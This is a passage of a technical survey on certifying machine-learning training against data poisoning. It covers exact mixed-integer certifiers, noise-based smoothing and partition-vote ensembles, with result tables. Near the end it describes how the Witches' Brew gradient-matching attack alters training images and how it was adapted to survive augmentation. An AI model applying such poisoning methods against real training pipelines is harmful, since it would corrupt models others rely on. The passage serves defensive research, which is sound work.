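BiCert was the first version of MIBP-Cert, which Lorenz and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025. The method solves each training step exactly. For a model with m parameters, it solves 2m programs per step, one for the minimum and one for the maximum of each new parameter. Their standard network for points in two half circles has 102 parameters, so each step needs 204 programs. MIBP-Cert then keeps only these minimums and maximums, and the next step starts from the box they form.

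The one-parameter model from the previous section, where the attacker may move the x of one of two training points by up to 0.1, shows how much exact steps can help. Each update is

new θ = θ − ¼[(θ − 1) + (θx − 1)x].

Minimising and maximising this formula over x and the box after the first step, [0.475, 0.525], gives [0.735, 0.763]. The new box is narrower, which cannot happen with interval arithmetic. After six steps, the exact-step box runs from 0.942 to 1.024, almost exactly the true range, while the interval box is more than 1 wide. With further training, the exact-step box and the true range both settle at 0.950 to 1.050.

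Lorenz and colleagues argue that exact steps remove the causes of divergence they had found in FullCert, and none of their runs diverged. But they do not account for the box that bounds the parameters between steps, which contains combinations of parameters that no training set could produce. With several parameters, the box can grow without limit even in a convex problem.

Take a linear model with three weights and the loss ½(ŷ − y)². Suppose that each feature has an average square of 1 and each pair of features has an average product of 0.9. At a learning rate of 0.1, the update for the first weight is

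new θ₁ = 0.9θ₁ − 0.09θ₂ − 0.09θ₃ + a constant.

If each weight has a range of width w, the exact range of the new θ₁ has width 0.9w + 0.09w + 0.09w = 1.08w. The box grows by 8% per step, although ordinary training would bring any two starting points closer together. Interval arithmetic would widen the box by at least 28% per step.

To certify a prediction, MIBP-Cert minimises the differences between logits over the final box instead of comparing their separate limits.

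### MIBP-Cert against interval methods

Lorenz and colleagues compared the methods on the half circles, with an attacker who can move every training point by up to ε. They took the FullCert figures from the earlier paper and trained new models with AGT, using a mixture of intervals and CROWN. The first and revised versions of their paper give different results for AGT. The times are averages over the first five epochs.

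| ε | FullCert, certified accuracy | AGT, first version | AGT, revised version | MIBP-Cert | MIBP-Cert, seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9% | 85.6% | 83.8% | 83.3% | 19 |
| 0.001 | 82.2% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% | 54 |
| 0.01 | 71.5% | 44.9% | 69.0% | 81.4% | 156 |

At the two smaller radii the methods perform about equally well. At 0.01, MIBP-Cert certifies about 10 percentage points more than FullCert.

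Some of that difference comes from the two methods certifying different training runs, rather than from looser bounds. FullCert's models trained on 1,000 points with a learning rate of 0.01 for up to 100 epochs, and its certificates also allow the test input to be perturbed. MIBP-Cert's models trained on 100 points with a learning rate of 0.1, typically for 5 to 10 epochs. With batches of 100, MIBP-Cert's runs typically took 5 to 10 steps, compared with up to 1,000 for FullCert's.

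AGT is a fairer comparison, since Lorenz and colleagues matched its network and threat model to their own. In the revised figures, MIBP-Cert leads by 12 percentage points at ε = 0.01, down from 37 in the first version. The models still cannot have been identical, because AGT scored slightly higher at the two smaller radii, and exact steps can never certify fewer points than intervals on the same training run. AGT's lead at those radii is at most half a percentage point in the revised figures, so most of MIBP-Cert's 12-point lead is probably due to tighter bounds.

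Lorenz and colleagues also conclude that MIBP-Cert is much more stable across random seeds than FullCert. They report standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.06 for MIBP-Cert and 3.6 to 11.2 for FullCert, but these figures are probably in different units. The test set has 200 points, so certified accuracy changes in steps of 0.5 percentage points, and the standard deviation over ten runs must be at least 0.15 percentage points unless all ten agree. The MIBP-Cert figures are too small to be percentage points, so they look like fractions, which would make them 5 to 6 percentage points. In that case, MIBP-Cert varies less than FullCert only at the largest radius.

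The extra precision takes a lot of computing. An epoch takes 0.014 seconds with plain intervals. For MIBP-Cert at ε = 0.01, the first epoch took 9 seconds, the fifth 321 and the tenth 12,502. The ten epochs together took 6.8 hours, compared with less than four minutes at ε = 0.0001. A wider box leaves the sign of more ReLU inputs undecided, and the solver may have to consider both cases for each one.

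Running time also increases with model size. For a single epoch at ε = 0.01, a network with 27 parameters took 0.75 seconds and one with 152 parameters took 27.7 seconds. The time grew 37-fold while the number of parameters grew less than sixfold, although Lorenz and colleagues describe the time as roughly corresponding to the number of parameters. Later epochs take longer than the first.

### From a linear relaxation to the exact program

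If one program covers several steps or the whole run, the box between steps is unnecessary. Sosnin and colleagues tested this approach and simplified versions of the program that are easier to solve in *Abstract Gradient Training*.

The exact program contains products of unknowns and binary variables. Replacing each product with linear constraints gives a mixed-integer linear program. Letting the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1 gives a quadratic program. Doing both gives a linear program, the only one of these programs known to be solvable in polynomial time. All of these simplifications are sound because they only add feasible solutions.

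The linear limits on a product c = ab are called a McCormick envelope. If a lies in [a_L, a_U] and b lies in [b_L, b_U], then (a − a_L)(b − b_L) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives the first limit, and the other three follow in the same way:

- c ≥ a_L b + b_L a − a_L b_L
- c ≥ a_U b + b_U a − a_U b_U
- c ≤ a_L b + b_U a − a_L b_U
- c ≤ a_U b + b_L a − a_U b_L

Suppose a and b both lie in [0.9, 1.1]. Interval arithmetic only restricts c to [0.81, 1.21]. The envelope also links c to a and b, so when a and b are both 1, c must lie in [0.99, 1.01]. The envelope's largest error is a quarter of the product of the two interval widths, which is 0.01 here. Halving both widths would reduce it to 0.0025.

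Allowing the binary variables to take fractional values can introduce larger errors. If the input to a ReLU is u = 0, its output should be 0. With L = −1 and U = 1, setting a = ½ allows an output of up to 0.5. With L = −10 and U = 10, it allows up to 5. The constants L and U don't change the exact program's answer, but they strongly affect the result once a can be fractional. Fractional values also help the attacker, who could use a budget of n = 1 to move ten points by a tenth of ε each.

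Removing the products makes the program larger. The examples in a batch share one copy of each weight, but the product of a weight and an activation differs between examples. For a layer of 50 units and a batch of 100, the quadratic version needs about 7,500 variables per step (50² + 50 × 100), and the linear version needs about 250,000 (50² × 100).

### One flipped label on the half circles

Sosnin and colleagues compared these versions on a half-circles dataset of 128 training points. The model was a support vector machine with cubic features and ten parameters, trained for 14 batches. The attacker could flip one label.

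One way to tighten the bounds is to cut training into windows and solve each window as one mixed-integer program, passing a box of parameter bounds from each window to the next. The table gives the width of the final box, summed over the ten parameters, with the running time in seconds in brackets. Plain intervals gave a width of 339.7 in 2.2 seconds.

| Batches per window | Linear | Quadratic | Mixed-integer linear | Exact |
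|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311.3 (66) | 296.4 (4,418) | 207.5 (355) | 198.5 (290) |
| 3 | 275.4 (59.7) | 244.8 (28,954) | 78.2 (37,849) | 79.0 (54,192) |
| 5 | 243.7 (85.5) | 233.5 (30,689) | 55.8 (58,724) | 52.2 (54,634) |
| 7 | 228.5 (105) | 220.7 (25,170) | 65.5 (66,705) | 65.1 (67,847) |
| 14 (whole run) | 207.7 (157) | 201.9 (33,157) | 16.6 (9,020) | 15.3 (3,240) |

The width of 15.3 is exact. There are only 128 possible flips, so Sosnin and colleagues could retrain the model with each one, and for each limit of the box they found a flip that reaches it. Plain intervals therefore gave a box 22 times too wide.

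Most of the looseness came from the boxes between steps. The exact program with one batch per window has the same design as MIBP-Cert, and its box was still 13 times too wide. This is partly because a later window has no record of which label the attacker flipped earlier, so it must allow a new flip.

Keeping the binary variables whole mattered much more than keeping the products exact. For the whole run, replacing the products with linear limits raised the width only from 15.3 to 16.6, while allowing fractional binaries raised it to 201.9. The quadratic program was also slow because its products make it non-convex. If an exact solution is impractical, the linear program is a better choice than the quadratic one, since it took less than three minutes and gave a box almost as narrow.

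Windows of seven batches gave wider boxes than windows of five in both mixed-integer versions, probably because more programs reached the time limit of 3,600 seconds. A solver that runs out of time returns a valid but looser bound.

The exact program for the whole run was much faster to solve than the programs for windows of three to seven batches, probably because it starts from known parameters. The choice of label then determines everything else, so there are only 129 possible training runs, including the clean one. A later window starts from a box that contains infinitely many models. The advantage would probably be smaller for an attacker who moves features, since the number of possible training runs is then infinite.

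Even the exact box failed to certify a small share of the predictions that no flip could change. Each limit is exact on its own, but the box also includes combinations of parameter values that no single flip produces. Sosnin and colleagues suggest also bounding weighted sums of parameters, such as θ₁ + θ₂, which would cut off some corners of the box.

### One program for the attack, training and testing

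The final box is unnecessary if the program also includes evaluation on the test set, as in Sosnin and colleagues' exact certifier of February 2026. For each test point, a binary variable records the class that the final model predicts, and the solver maximises the total number of errors. This maximum gives the exact worst-case accuracy.

The solver uses branch and bound. Suppose the best attack found so far causes 6 errors. The solver splits the problem in two, for example by whether the attacker poisons point 17, and solves an easier, relaxed version of each half. If the relaxed maximum is 5 errors without point 17 and 11 with it, the solver can discard the first half, because no attack in it beats the one already found. No attack can therefore cause more than 11 errors, and the solver splits the second half further.

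The solver gives both an attack and a certificate at every stage. Any solution that satisfies all the constraints is a working attack, because it contains a permitted training set. The upper limit, or dual bound, is a certificate. Both are still valid if time runs out before the damage from the best attack reaches the upper limit. Anyone can check the attack by retraining on it, but the certificate is harder to check because it relies on the solver's floating-point arithmetic.

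Sosnin and colleagues added three techniques to speed up the search:

- **Local search for attacks:** a separate routine swaps a few poisoned points for clean ones, retrains many models at once on a graphics processor and passes any better attack to the solver. For label flips it can also prove that an attack is optimal by trying every combination, but only for budgets of up to about four.
- **Tighter limits on test outputs:** the big-M constants for test predictions include the looseness of all the training before them. Tightening them separately for 20 test points would take 40 programs, each nearly as hard as the original. The certifier instead bounds the output for one imaginary test point, which can lie anywhere in a region containing the real ones. This takes two programs.
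- **Separate variables for inserted points:** if any training point could become an arbitrary one, all of them would need loose limits. The certifier instead adds n extra points and lets their gradients replace those of the removed points, so the clean points keep their tight limits.

On the Iris flower dataset with eight arbitrary replacements, the certificate improved faster with the tighter limits, but they had little effect on the attack. The local search quickly found strong attacks and greatly shortened the time to prove an attack optimal.

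### What the exact certifier has solved

All the experiments used a model with a single linear layer, although the constraints also cover networks with ReLUs. Each program ran for up to one hour on eight processor threads.

| Dataset | Training points | Test points | Features | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two classes | 80 | 20 | 4 | replace 8 points with arbitrary ones |
| Diabetes, regression | 320 | 89 | 10 | change 50 labels by up to 0.5 |
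| Halfmoons | 100 | 40 | 9, after a polynomial expansion | flip labels |

On the Diabetes dataset, the attacker's goal was to stop training from converging, so the solver maximised the training loss summed over all steps. The optimal attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling.

On Halfmoons, integer programming can prove an attack optimal for at most five flipped labels, which is only slightly beyond the reach of exhaustive search. Trying every attack with up to four flips means training about 4.1 million small models, compared with 79 million for up to five. Integer programming is more useful for attacks on features, which no finite search can cover.

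The solver could handle 50 changed labels on Diabetes but only five on Halfmoons, probably because the two use different losses. For a linear model with squared error and fixed features, every training step is linear in the labels and parameters, so the training constraints contain no products and need no binary variables. The hinge loss on Halfmoons needs a binary variable for every example in every step.

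Sosnin and colleagues attribute the 0% certified accuracy of earlier incomplete methods on these tasks to the small datasets. The Iris experiment used batches of 20, so an interval method has to assume that eight poisoned points could make up 40% of every batch. The exact certifier takes its big-M constants from the same kind of interval calculation, so its certificate is never weaker than an interval one, even if the solver runs out of time.

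The paper prints the derivative of the hinge loss as −2yh, but it stores labels as 0 and 1, for which the derivative is −(2y − 1)h. In an implementation that used the printed formula, points with label 0 would have no effect on training.

### What limits scale

The number of binary variables is the main obstacle. A program for the whole run needs one for each ReLU on each example in a batch at each training step. For the network that AGT certified on household electricity data, that would be about 100 million. MIBP-Cert's network for the half circles has 20 hidden units and batches of 100, so each of its programs has about 2,000 binary variables for the ReLUs.

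In the worst case, the time to solve a mixed-integer program grows exponentially with the number of binary variables. Many of these variables can be fixed in advance because interval limits already show that the unit is always on or always off. Problems with small radii and short training runs are therefore much faster to solve, and tighter starting limits save time without changing the exact answer.

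Common training choices add to the difficulty. Momentum and the Adam optimiser need extra variables at every step. Activation functions other than ReLU require approximations. For inputs between 0 and 1, for example, Lorenz and colleagues bound the sigmoid function between the lines 0.25x + 0.48 and 0.25x + 0.5. Using more line segments tightens the bounds but makes the program larger.

Both groups suggest compromises they have not yet tested. Lorenz and colleagues propose using integer programming only where precision matters most and intervals elsewhere. Sosnin and colleagues propose bounding each example's gradient in a separate small optimization problem, so many computers can share the work.

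For larger models, researchers still use the methods that need less computation. In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker used AGT with intervals and CROWN, instead of integer programs, to compute bounds for classification layers trained on top of large language models.

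## Certifying a changed learner: added noise and voting ensembles

The certifiers described so far bound what an attacker can do to a given training procedure. Another option is to replace the procedure with one that is easier to analyze. A trainer can add enough random noise to the data that a small malicious change has little effect, or train many models on separate parts of the data so that each changed point influences only one of them. In both cases, the models' votes determine the prediction, and the certificate follows from the margin of the vote.

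The proofs treat training as a black box, so they hold for networks of any size. But the guarantee applies to the outcome of the vote, not to the single model the trainer would otherwise have deployed.

### Adding noise to the training set

Researchers first developed randomised smoothing for test-time attacks. It classifies many noisy copies of one input and returns the most common answer. RAB, by Weber and colleagues, applies the idea to the whole training set:

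1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of every training point.
2. Train a model on the noisy data.
3. Repeat with fresh noise, typically 1,000 times.
4. For each test input, return the class that most of the models predict.

Let p_A be the probability that a model trained this way predicts the winning class, and let p_B be the same probability for the runner-up. The vote stays the same for all feature changes δ₁, δ₂, … that satisfy

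√(‖δ₁‖₂² + ‖δ₂‖₂² + …) < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

To see where the formula comes from, write the whole training set as one long list of numbers. An attack shifts this list by some distance s, and the noise turns the original and the shifted list into two overlapping Gaussian clouds. Some region of possible noisy lists leads to a vote for class A, and the first cloud gives that region probability p_A. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, identifies the region that loses most when the cloud shifts: everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. So after the attack,

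- class A still has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ), and
- the runner-up has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + s/σ).

Class A is certain to stay ahead as long as s is below the radius in the formula. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

Weber and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified from p_A and p_B alone, because for any larger change, some learner with the same two probabilities would switch its answer. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires other information about the learner, which smoothing is designed not to use.

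The defender doesn't know p_A exactly, so they estimate it from the votes and use a lower confidence limit, which exceeds the true value with probability at most β. RAB's experiments use β = 0.001. If 900 of 1,000 models vote for a class, the lower limit is about 0.87, and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.56.

Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models only proves that p_A is at least 0.993, so the radius cannot exceed 2.46σ. This probably explains why Weber and colleagues saw certified accuracy drop suddenly to zero beyond a certain radius. Doubling the limit by training more models would take about 17 million of them. Doubling σ also doubles the limit, but the models must then learn from much noisier data.

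### What the radius covers

Because the radius is a budget for the whole training set, a radius of 0.64 covers an attacker who moves 100 points by at most 0.064 each, or 10,000 points by at most 0.0064 each. It does not cover shifting every pixel of even one small colour image by 8/255.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On a 784-pixel image, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an ℓ2 length of 0.5 × √784 = 14, about 22 times the total change allowed across all the images.

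RAB covers changes to training features but not to labels or test inputs. Its underlying theorem could count a change to the test input towards the same budget if that input also received independent Gaussian noise. Weber and colleagues chose another method because they found that independent test noise gave a weaker bound.

The test input also needs noise, because models trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones. They compute this noise from a hash of the trained model's file, a number that the file's contents determine. Each model then has one fixed noise pattern, which the proof can treat as part of the model. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

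The shape of the noise determines which norm the certificate uses. For noise spread evenly over an interval of width w, Weber and colleagues prove that the vote is safe if the product of (1 − |δ|/w), taken over every feature of every training point, exceeds 1 − (p_A − p_B)/2. If p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, the vote is safe against a change of up to 0.4w to one feature, or against many tiny changes whose absolute values sum to less than about 0.51w. The second limit is close to an ℓ1 limit, which an attacker reaches much sooner than an ℓ2 limit when the changes are spread over many pixels. RAB's experiments use Gaussian noise because it gives a larger certified radius.

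### RAB's accuracy as the noise rises

The main experiments fine-tuned pretrained networks on only 0.1% of the training images, which is 60 images for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. With so few images, a given dataset-wide budget allows a much larger change to each one. Moving every image by 0.1 in ℓ2 norm gives a total ℓ2 norm of 0.77 for 60 images but 24.5 for all 60,000 in MNIST.

The attacker's pattern changed a single pixel and had an ℓ2 norm of 0.1. The certified accuracies below cover only the test images on which the backdoor fooled an ordinary model.

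| Dataset | σ | Models | Clean accuracy, ordinary model | Clean accuracy, RAB | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 1,000 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 0.2 | 200 | 93.0% | 91.6% | 15.9% |

Clean accuracy falls by only 3.2 percentage points at most, but the ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was already low. The paper's printed definition of certified accuracy compares the dataset-wide radius with the size of one pattern, which is correct only if the attacker poisons one image. The paper's algorithm first divides the radius by the square root of the number of poisoned images, and anyone using the method should do the same.

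A second set of results covers increasing values of σ. The networks were trained with differentially private gradient descent, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise. Their tasks were probably easier two-class ones, since clean accuracy on CIFAR images was about 77%. The attacker added a one-pixel pattern, of size 0.1, to 2% of the training images. Certified accuracy is measured on test images that carry the pattern.

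| Images | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 0.2 | Certified at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR | 0.5 | 77.1% | 72.9% | 67.1% |
| CIFAR | 1.0 | 75.0% | 69.4% | 64.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 83.3% | 65.3% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 67.4% | 49.7% | 38.9% |

On MNIST the extra noise did little harm, and at a radius of 2.0 it raised certified accuracy from 90.4% to 92.6%. On the ImageNet photographs, doubling the noise reduced clean accuracy by 16 points and lowered certified accuracy at both radii. Weber and colleagues report that more noise generally lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. A trainer therefore has to choose σ for the radius that matters, and on harder images certified accuracy may already be too low to be useful at the radii where more noise would help.

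RAB needs no sampling for a K-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a test point the most common label among the K training points closest to it. Weber and colleagues round distances to 200 levels and then compute the exact probability of each vote under Gaussian noise, which removes the 1,000 training runs and the chance of a failed confidence limit. Certifying one input took about 2.5 seconds. On a table of 4,601 emails, clean accuracy fell from 98.7% to 98.4%, and 36.4% of successfully attacked inputs were certifiably correct under the one-feature attack. On raw MNIST pixels the figure was 0.8%, because nearest neighbours in pixel space are a poor guide to what an image shows.

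### Removing the noise before training

Added noise can make the data hard to learn from, so Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, remove most of it before training. They use a diffusion model, a generative network trained to turn noisy images back into clean ones. They add Gaussian noise to every training image, denoise it in one step and train on the result.

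The proof is the same as RAB's. The denoiser receives only the noisy images, so denoising and training together count as the learner. The radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is RAB's formula with p_B set to 1 − p_A. The certificate protects a majority vote over many models, each trained on a separately noised and denoised copy of the data, against changes to training features. It does not cover label changes or test-time triggers, and it assumes the attacker could not poison the diffusion model's own training data. In 2025 Hong and colleagues retitled the paper *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* and narrowed its stated claim from p-norms in general, as in the original abstract, to the ℓ2 norm.

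The certificates used 10,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained for 15 seconds, for a total of 1.7 days on one graphics processor. Clean accuracy ranged from 92% at the lowest noise level to 58% at the highest.

Hong and colleagues also ran seven published attacks against one model, or a vote of four, trained on denoised data. These tests account for most of the paper's other results and are not certificates. The table shows how often the Witches' Brew attack caused a chosen CIFAR-10 test image to receive the attacker's label. The attacker knew the architecture and could change 500 of the 50,000 training images by up to 16/255 per pixel.

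| σ | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 92.3% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 86.5% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 71.9% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 46.0% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 41.3% | 7% |

The slight rise at high noise probably reflects ordinary mistakes by inaccurate models. An ℓ2 version of the same attack was harder to stop and still succeeded in 54% of runs at σ = 0.1. Adding noise reduced accuracy much less when the victim only fine-tuned a pretrained network. Noise of 0.1 cut the success of the strongest ℓ∞ attack from 100% to zero, while clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 93.3%.

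None of these attacks falls within the certified radius. Changing every pixel of one image by 16/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 3.48, and doing so to 500 images gives a total of 78. Even if all 10,000 certification models had used σ = 1.0 and voted unanimously, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be at most 3.2, too small for one fully altered image. Hong and colleagues describe their guarantee as covering an ℓ∞ change of 2 pixel levels. That is an ℓ2 distance of 0.43 for one image, which the guarantee could plausibly cover, but 9.7 for 500 images. The paper defines its bound over the whole dataset, so the claim can hold only for very few poisoned images.

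One of Hong and colleagues' methods for recovering accuracy also invalidates the proof. It trains the model for a few epochs on the original, possibly poisoned data, then on the denoised data. They argue that the guarantee still holds because smoothing works with any training algorithm. But the proof requires that the attacker's changes reach the model only through the noisy data, and here the starting weights come from training on the original data. Starting from a network pretrained on other images is safe if the attacker could not influence those images. In the setting of the table, starting from a pretrained network raised accuracy at σ = 0.5 from 46.0% to 67.7%, though in the fine-tuning experiments a similar change lowered it from 90.8% to 58.6%.

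### Noise for labels and for counted changes

Smoothing can also use noise that flips values instead of shifting them. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, explains a version for label flipping that trains an ensemble on randomly flipped labels. The larger the voting margin, the more malicious flips the vote can withstand.

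Early attempts to do the same for features had little success. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) concluded in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* that the approach was possible in theory but existing smoothing methods had limited effect. According to Lorenz and colleagues, the paper's experiment used 100 black-and-white digits and tolerated changes to two pixels in total across the training images and the test image.

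BagFlip, published in 2022, combines flipping noise with bagging, in which each model trains on a random sample of the data. Its certificate measures an attack by the number of changes, as an ℓ0 norm does. In the results that Lorenz and colleagues reproduce, the attacker may flip one feature or label in each of a given percentage of the training images.

The handwritten 1s and 7s show why neither BagFlip's guarantee nor FullCert's covers the other's threat model. Under FullCert, an attacker can change all 784 pixels in all 13,007 training images, about 10 million changes, but each by at most the radius of 0.0001. BagFlip allows one change per image in some of the images, but that change can turn a pixel from black to white, which is 10,000 times FullCert's radius.

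BagFlip works only on features with a limited number of possible values, such as pixels rounded to black or white. Rounding also defends against very small changes. If the clean images use 256 brightness levels, scaled from 0 to 1, rounding every pixel to the nearest level undoes any shift smaller than 1/510, or about 0.002. Rounding before training therefore protects completely against an attacker with a radius of 0.0001, without reducing accuracy. This makes FullCert's result on digits better evidence about the method than about a threat to stored images. Its guarantee matters more for continuous measurements, which have no fixed levels to round to.

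### Giving each training point to one voter

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA), by Levine and Feizi, uses a voting ensemble and needs no added noise. A fixed rule, usually a hash of the training point, divides the data into separate parts. A separate model trains on each part, with a fixed random seed, and the models vote.

Suppose 50 models, each trained on a separate part of the training set, classify an image, with 35 votes for "dog", 10 for "cat" and 5 for other classes. Inserting or removing one training point affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. In the worst case that vote goes from "dog" to "cat", which reduces the lead of 25 by two. After 12 such changes "dog" still leads by 23 to 22, so the prediction is certified against any 12 insertions or removals. In general, the number of changes certified is half the lead, rounded down, with an adjustment for how the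 vote breaks ties.

A replacement counts as two changes, so the same vote covers only six replacements. But if the attacker can only edit points in place, the trainer can assign points to voters by their position in the file or by another property the attacker cannot change. Each edited point then stays with the same voter, so the vote covers 12 edits. If the attacker can only flip labels, the trainer can also assign points by a hash of their features alone.

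The proof makes no assumption about how a changed training point affects a voter, so a shift of 0.0001 in one pixel counts the same as a completely new image. DPA is therefore strong against large changes to a few points. But if every training point may move slightly, every voter may change its vote, and DPA certifies nothing at any radius above zero.

The table compares the two examples: a noise-based vote with a radius of 0.64, and the partition vote above with points assigned by position.

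| Attack | Total ℓ2 change | Noise-based vote | Partition vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn one pixel of one image from black to white | 1.0 | not covered | covered |
| Replace 12 images with unrelated ones | large | not covered | covered |
| Move 100 images by 0.05 each | 0.5 | covered | not covered |
| Move 10,000 images by 0.006 each | 0.6 | covered | not covered |
| Move 10,000 images by 0.01 each | 1.0 | not covered | not covered |

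An ensemble of k voters can never certify more than k/2 changes, even if all of them agree. More voters raise this limit but leave each voter with less data. The loss of accuracy can be large. Hong and colleagues tested run-off election, a 2023 refinement of DPA, on CIFAR-10 with 250 voters. It reached about 70% accuracy, compared with 92% for an undefended network.

Rearranging the partitions may bring little further improvement. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) cites a conjecture implying that DPA and its extension, Finite Aggregation, are asymptotically optimal against poisoning without triggers. If the conjecture holds, large improvements would have to come from assuming more about the attacker, such as a limit on distance, or about the learner.

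### PECAN and triggers in the test input

DPA assumes that the attacker does not alter the test input. PECAN removes that assumption. Like DPA, it trains one network on each part of the data. Then, for each test input, it uses an existing certifier for trained models to check whether any permitted trigger could change each network's prediction. Networks that fail the check abstain from the vote.

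The certificate counts every abstention as a possible vote for the runner-up. Suppose 27 of the 50 networks are certified for "dog", 8 for "cat" and 5 for other classes, and 10 abstain. In the worst case, all 10 abstaining networks vote for "cat", which leaves "dog" ahead by 27 to 18. The prediction therefore withstands four insertions or removals together with any permitted trigger, compared with 12 for the earlier vote without triggers.

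PECAN's guarantee is stronger than RAB's. PECAN proves that the poisoned ensemble gives an input with a trigger the same label that the clean ensemble gives the original input, whereas RAB's guarantee can hold even if the trigger fools both ensembles. But PECAN counts a small change to a training point the same as a large one, so like DPA it provides no certificate when every point may change.

PECAN's design could in principle cover that case. If a certifier such as FullCert showed that a voter's prediction stays the same when all its training points move slightly, that voter could keep its vote, and the others would abstain. Whether enough voters would pass this check depends on how loose the certifier's bounds are for networks trained on small parts of the data.

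Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on digits, CIFAR-10 and a malware dataset. PECAN computed a certificate in seconds, while BagFlip took hours, and it matched or outperformed BagFlip. It also reduced the average success rate of two backdoor attacks from 90.2% to 0.7% and from 66.4% to 2.2%.

Another advantage is that the guarantee is certain, whereas a noise-based certificate can fail with probability β for each prediction. Reusing the same 1,000 models for 10,000 test inputs at β = 0.001 could produce ten invalid certificates on average. Zhang and colleagues write that such methods must therefore retrain their models after a limited number of predictions. A defender can instead fix the number of predictions in advance and divide β by it, which reduces the certified radius only modestly when the vote is clear. For 10,000 predictions, β becomes 0.0000001, and the largest possible radius at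 σ = 0.5 falls from 1.23 to 1.07. The problem is harder for a service with no fixed limit on the number of predictions.

### Flipped labels on MNIST

Sosnin and colleagues compared their interval method, AGT, with DPA and label smoothing on MNIST, against an attacker who flips training labels. AGT certified more predictions than smoothing when there were few flips, and fewer when there were many. It never outperformed DPA, whose ensemble had 3,000 models.

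The comparison is informative but not controlled. Sosnin and colleagues copied the curves for DPA and smoothing from the original papers, so the models and data preparation differ. The smoothing method applies only to linear models. AGT also covers a somewhat stronger attacker, who can use the full number of flips in every batch. It performs especially poorly on tasks with many classes, such as classifying the ten digits.

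With 3,000 voters and 60,000 training images, each DPA model learns from about 20 images. Sosnin and colleagues point out that the ensemble takes 3,000 times as much storage as one model. Every prediction also requires 3,000 model evaluations. Training compute need not rise in proportion, because the parts are disjoint and an epoch for all the voters still processes each image once. RAB needs more training compute, since each of its 1,000 models trains on the whole dataset.

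Flipped labels are close to the best case for a partition vote. A flip is a large change to a single point, which widens AGT's bounds considerably, but DPA's guarantee does not depend on the size of the change. Small changes to features favor AGT instead. On the household electricity data, AGT's bounds were still informative when an attacker could alter every record, and no number of voters would help against that threat.

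Newer work has reduced the ensembles' lead even for label flips. The kernel method of Mohgaonkar and colleagues certifies some CIFAR-10 predictions against more flips than an earlier voting ensemble could. Their paper also extends exact certification to partition ensembles, so a voter whose data contains a flipped label no longer has to count as lost.

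## What attacks can and cannot show about the worst case

A successful attack limits what any sound certificate for the same training procedure and threat model can guarantee. A failed attack sets no such limit, and it doesn't prove robustness either, because a better attack may exist. So far, the damage done by known attacks has matched the certified bound only on small problems, such as the linear models for which Sosnin and colleagues found attacks and proved them optimal.

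An attack limits a certificate only if both apply to the same setting. Many certificates hold for one random seed, while attack papers usually report an average over several. An average success rate of 90% limits what a typical run can certify, but the attack could still fail on the seed a trainer uses.

### A few altered images and one target

Before 2020, most attacks of this kind worked only on victims who fine-tuned a pretrained network. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) attacked networks trained from scratch. The attacker wants the network to give one chosen test image a chosen wrong label. The method, gradient matching, alters a few training images so that training on them moves the parameters in roughly the same direction as training on the test image with the wrong label would. The altered images keep their correct labels.

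The table shows how often the target received the attacker's label when the victim trained a ResNet-18, a common image network.

| Training set | Images altered | Largest change per pixel | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 16/255 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, public benchmark | 1% | 8/255 | 45% to 55% |
| ImageNet, over a million photographs | 0.05% | 8/255 | 80% |

The attacker knew the network's architecture but not its starting parameters or the order of the data. The first figure comes from ten targets, with eight newly trained networks for each, and the second from 100 fixed scenarios.

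The same experiments show that a failed attack can be misleading. On the benchmark, the four older attacks in the comparison never succeeded against ResNet-18. Gradient matching succeeded every time at 16/255 when the victim trained without random changes to the images. When the victim randomly shifted, cropped and flipped the images during training, as most trainers do, success fell to 32.5%. It rose again to 91% once the attacker allowed for these changes, so a defender who relied on the lower figure would have overestimated the protection.

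### Small changes to every image

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who alters the whole training set to ruin the model's overall accuracy. Its practical example is a social media company that alters its users' photographs so that nobody who copies them can train a useful model on them.

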